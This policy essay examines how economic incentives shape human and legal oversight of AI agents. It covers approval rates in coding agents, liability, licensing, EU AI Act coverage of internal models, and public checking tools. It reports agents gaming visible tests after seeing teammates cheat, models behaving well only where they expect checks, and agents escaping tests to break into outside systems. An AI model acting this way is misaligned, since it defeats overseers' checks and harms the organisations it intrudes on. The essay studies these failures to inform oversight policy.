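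Rejecting one agent's cheat does not always stop other agents from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. A company that lets agents share their work would have to remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as label them.

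Correcting a model through training has a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues point out that penalising a reward-seeking model may only teach it what the grader looks for in that setting. The model would then behave well wherever it expected to be checked, and a good result on a test such as Gray Swan's would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Customers can also punish only the failures they notice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. The complaints are unverified, but they suggest that most of the misbehaviour users notice does little lasting harm. They can't be used to estimate the harm from failures that no user noticed.

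Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes a month and customers can see 80 of them. If the lab corrects 90 percent of the visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones, 8 visible and 20 hidden mistakes remain. The total has fallen by almost three-quarters, but the hidden share has risen from 20 to 71 percent. Customers who see 8 mistakes where they used to see 80 will probably trust the model with more work, including work where they would not notice a mistake.

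## Whether labs move toward work with few human and legal checks

Every check on an AI's output adds to the cost of using it, so labs and their customers have a reason to prefer work with few checks. Suppose two occupations pay equally well and are equally easy to train for. If this preference matters, AI should spread faster in the one where fewer people have to approve the work and fewer laws punish mistakes.

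AI may enter a field that never had much oversight, such as advertising copy, or one where people do check the work. In the second case, the checking may then shrink because it is slow and expensive compared with the AI. The public has about as much protection as before when an advertising agency adopts AI, but less when a hospital stops having doctors read its scans. Researchers need to know who adopts AI to detect the first kind of change, and what happens to the checks afterwards to detect the second.

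Software developers in the United States generally need no licence, but their work is also easy to verify. Both are reasons to expect early automation, so we can't tell from programming alone whether labs move toward work with few human and legal checks.

### How often people approve what agents do

Once AI is cheap, human review is one of the largest costs left to cut. In the earlier example of a two-hour task, a worker costs $120, while the AI costs $3, redoing its failures costs $24, and checking its output costs $20. Suppose this $20 check lets a $10,000 error through in 1 percent of cases, and a quicker $5 check lets it through in 2 percent. The careful check costs $15 more and prevents $100 of expected harm. But an employer who bears only a tenth of the harm would save just $10 by spending the extra $15, so it will choose the quick check.

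Coding agents provide some of the best data on whether people cut back on checking. Claude Code's original settings required the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. The high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, since most commands are harmless. When Claude presents a whole plan, they reject it 39 percent of the time, so they do seem to think about larger decisions.

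People also approve fewer steps as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, which may be a better use of their attention.

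An experiment by Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval wasn't protecting people very well. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 13.6 percent of the testers caught it. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

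An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the ones it missed, so adding a person to the automated check would have improved it very little. But the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Willison accepts that constant requests tire people out, but points out that the automated check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

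In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, so the practice is spreading beyond programming. Among business customers, people who use the check produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which gives employers a reason to allow it, although the most productive programmers may also be the quickest to adopt it.

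Human involvement remains common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude. In a sample from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of agents' actions, and that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see any later review in customers' systems.

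Code review is under similar pressure. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a large code-sharing site, has more than doubled since late 2025. The company that set out to double its programmers' output also gave part of its code review to AI tools and did not see a rise in reversed changes.

Customers are therefore cutting back on human checks, but so far there is little sign that the work has got worse. Better models may justify some of the reduction. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

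Most of these checks are the customer's own, but outsiders often rely on them. People who use a banking app can't read its code, so they depend on someone at the bank to read it.

### Licences, signatures and lawsuits

In medicine, legal practice and auditing, the law often requires a qualified person to take responsibility for the work. Licence requirements make checking more expensive because the customer has to pay a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, to do it. Legal liability makes the customer or the professional pay for more of the harm from a missed error.

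Courts have already applied such rules to the use of AI. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, a kind of penalty an advertising agency doesn't risk by publishing a weak slogan.

The four example occupations also differ in the human and legal checks they face. Payroll clerks need no licence, but tax authorities receive the results and employees see their payslips. Chief executives of listed US companies must personally certify the accounts, although no official approves their strategy. Customer service representatives and software developers usually face few required checks, except in industries such as banking and aviation.

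Regulation can slow the spread of technology. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, a 2009 paper by the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, compared US states with different medical privacy laws and found that laws restricting hospitals from sharing patients' information reduced the adoption of electronic medical records by roughly a quarter. Part of the value of electronic records comes from exchanging them, and the laws made this harder. AI that reads scans or drafts notes may be useful within a single hospital, so the same laws could affect it less.

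Data on how businesses use agents fit the claim less well. Software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions in Anthropic's sample, while customer service, sales and finance each made up a few percent at most. Finance is heavily regulated, but most sales and customer service jobs require no licence. If a lack of legal checks were the main attraction, the shares for sales and customer service should be much closer to that of software engineering. The comparison is rough because a coding agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task.

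Regulation may affect how much autonomy agents get more than it affects whether businesses use them. On a scale from 1 to 10, agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7. Anthropic chose these as extreme examples and couldn't tell whether the trades were real, so the scores are only weak evidence of a pattern.

A better test would compare the same task in places with different rules. If one state required an accountant to sign a certain report and a neighbouring state did not, researchers could see where firms adopted AI first and whether they kept checking its work.

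### Why regulated work still attracts labs

Labs have built products for regulated professions. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025, and later launched the legal product that lost it much of Spellbook's business. Both labs also sell products for health care. These fields pay well, and a large bank can pay staff to check what a model produces.

Regulated customers also pay for features that make AI easier to oversee. Anthropic's plan for large companies has included audit logs (records of who did what) since it launched in 2024. A bank's compliance department may require such records before it approves a purchase, so a product that nobody can inspect is worth less to this kind of buyer, even if it is cheap to run.

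Oversight can make work easier to automate. Tax rules require employers to keep payroll records, and a lab can use those records as answers to train a model against. Accounting standards also require companies to report their finances in a common format. Payroll is therefore one of the easiest occupations to train a model for, and its results go to an outside authority.

The history of adoption also counts against the claim that AI is adopted first where checks are weakest. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They expect the pressure to skip checks to come later, as agents take on longer tasks. Their theory therefore allows for AI to do mostly easily verified work at first, before competition pushes firms to use it for work they can't verify.

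Work that is easy for the customer to check can still lack outside oversight, as with the program that sorts job applications. So if labs prefer work that is easy to check, they won't necessarily automate work that the public can oversee.

### AI that labs use themselves

A lab that uses AI in its own research doesn't have to persuade an outside customer to buy the result, and outsiders may never learn of a mistake. Labs also use some models internally before they release them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and cites METR's estimate that labs' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.

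Outsiders have some ways to check what labs do internally. METR has assessed Anthropic's research, although Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to describe its risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk disclosures take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing. But a prospectus protects investors, and many of the people a model could harm own no shares. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

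The European Commission has stronger legal powers but limited capacity to use them. It can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to a legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Before the new enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

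Labs would have strong reasons to automate their own research even under close oversight, because faster research helps them keep customers. Weak oversight removes an obstacle that might otherwise slow them down, but it probably isn't what attracts them to this work.

### The EU's research exemption

The question of whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased AI became urgent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

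The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office is asking developers of advanced models, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies.

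The dispute over testing is about Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the Commission's inquiry, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides from the Euronews article. The lawyer Barry Scannell argued that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

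The official's reading would allow regulators to act after an accident but not to inspect the laboratory beforehand. The Commission took a broader view, telling Soares that developers must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, said experts have yet to agree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a lab releases a model. The Act regulates products and is built around the moment they reach the market.

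A lab's everyday use of an unreleased model raises a different problem, because the lab may have finished testing the model and put it to work. Pistillo sets out an argument that the Act can cover this:

1. To use a general-purpose model for real work, a lab usually builds it into a system with tools, such as access to code and computing power.
2. The lab puts that system into service when its own staff start using it.
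3. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory passages, treats a model as on the market once its developer puts such a system into service.
4. The Act's duties for general-purpose models then apply, even if no customer can buy the model.

The same recital also supports the opposite view, because it excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab that claimed this exclusion for its research would struggle to argue that an agent building its next commercial model isn't essential to a product.

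Labs could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly. On this reading, a general-purpose model that also helps the legal department would not qualify, and the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals law to show where the line might fall. That law gives more freedom to small experiments under controlled conditions than to work on new products or production methods.

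By that standard, a small model trained to behave deceptively so that researchers can study deception would probably be exempt, but a model that makes training commercial models more efficient would not. Many projects fall between these examples. A discovery in basic research may become part of the next commercial model, and some pure science, such as particle physics, is done on an enormous scale. Pistillo treats whether the Act applies to internal use as an open question.

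A broad exemption would create a bad incentive, because labs could avoid the Act's duties by keeping their strongest models for internal research instead of selling them. Pistillo adds that the Act might then cover less capable, specialised systems that labs use internally but exclude the more capable general ones.

Even clear duties need enforcement. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with two people involved in EU policy, Jahangir (2026) notes that scientific advisers are calling for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

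### Measures that change the customer's sum

Governments can make careful checking more attractive by changing what the customer pays. The table continues the example of the two-hour task, on the assumption that without new rules the employer bears a tenth of the harm from errors. It includes only errors that the worker wouldn't have made. The public tool in the last two rows reduces the cost of a careful check from $20 to $4 and its rate of missed errors from 1 to 0.5 percent.

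| Measure | Employer's cheapest choice | Cost to the employer | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI with a quick check | $52 | $232 |
| Full liability for errors | Keep the worker | $120 | $120 |
| Required sign-off, done carefully | AI with a careful check | $57 | $147 |
| Required sign-off, as a formality | AI with a careless check | $67 | $247 |
| Insurance without new liability | AI with a quick check | $52 | $232 |
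| Publicly funded checking tool | AI with the tool | $36 | $81 |
| Full liability and the tool | AI with the tool | $81 | $81 |

**Liability** makes the employer count harm to other people, and it can work even when it covers only part of that harm. If victims could recover damages for half the harm, AI with a careful check would cost the employer $97, compared with $132 for AI with a quick check and $120 for the worker, so the employer would still use AI but check it carefully. Liability also applies in fields without licences, since a court can award damages to anyone who can show that an error harmed them.

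That condition is often hard to meet. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a discounted fare. Few customers would bring a case over so little money, and a person may never find out that a program wrongly rejected their job application.

Jahangir reports that the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and that some members of the European Parliament say this leaves people and businesses without full protection. Gori told Soares that under the EU's existing product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's consent. Courts would have to decide whether a lab can make this argument about an agent that escaped, or must show what it did to prevent the escape.

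There is some evidence that liability encourages safer technology. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after US states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Buyers who face smaller lawsuits have less reason to pay for tools that prevent mistakes. The study concerns medical devices, not AI, and excessive liability could also keep useful products off the market.

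**Required human sign-off** adds a fixed checking cost and is useful only if the person who signs really checks. In the approval experiment, however, testers missed more than 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. In the table, a careless signature leaves everyone worse off than no rule, since the employer pays for a check that finds no more errors than a quick look. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests it would be better to have people approve a few important decisions and software check the routine steps.

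Sign-off rules can also raise prices without improving results. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Morris Kleiner and colleagues, found that stricter US state limits on what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor raised the price of a routine child health examination by 3 to 16 percent. It found no evidence that the limits improved infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Nurse practitioners are trained professionals, so the result may not carry over to AI. But it suggests that a government should test whether a required signature catches errors before making the requirement permanent.

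**Insurance** replaces a small chance of a large loss with a regular premium. By itself it changes little, because an employer will insure only the harm it would have to pay for. With full liability, a fair premium for each task would be $100 with a careful check and $200 with a quick one, so an employer that checked carefully would save $100 per task in premiums. Insurance also helps when a firm is too small to pay for the worst damage it could cause and might otherwise ignore that risk.

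This works only if insurers can tell how carefully a firm checks. If they charged every firm $200, careful firms would pay for other firms' mistakes and have no reason to keep checking. Insurers have solved similar problems by inspecting what they insure, as the Hartford Steam Boiler company did with boilers in the nineteenth century. But they have little data on rare AI accidents, and models change every few months. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will sell AI's work together with a promise to cover its failures.

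**Public funding for checking tools** lowers the cost of a careful check without forcing anyone to use the tools. In the example, the tool is so cheap that even an employer who ignores most of the harm to others will choose it. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should treat such tools, and the reliable records they depend on, as public goods. A company that builds a good test for errors in medical notes can't easily charge every patient who benefits, so private companies are likely to build too few of these tests.

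The results on automated approval show that software can be much better than a tired person at checking, at least for dangerous commands. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the automated check, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic arranged this work because it had a product to sell. Public money could do more where no seller has a reason to look for errors, for example when software wrongly rejects job applicants. The checking tools would still need independent testing, since an AI checker can miss the same errors as the model it checks.
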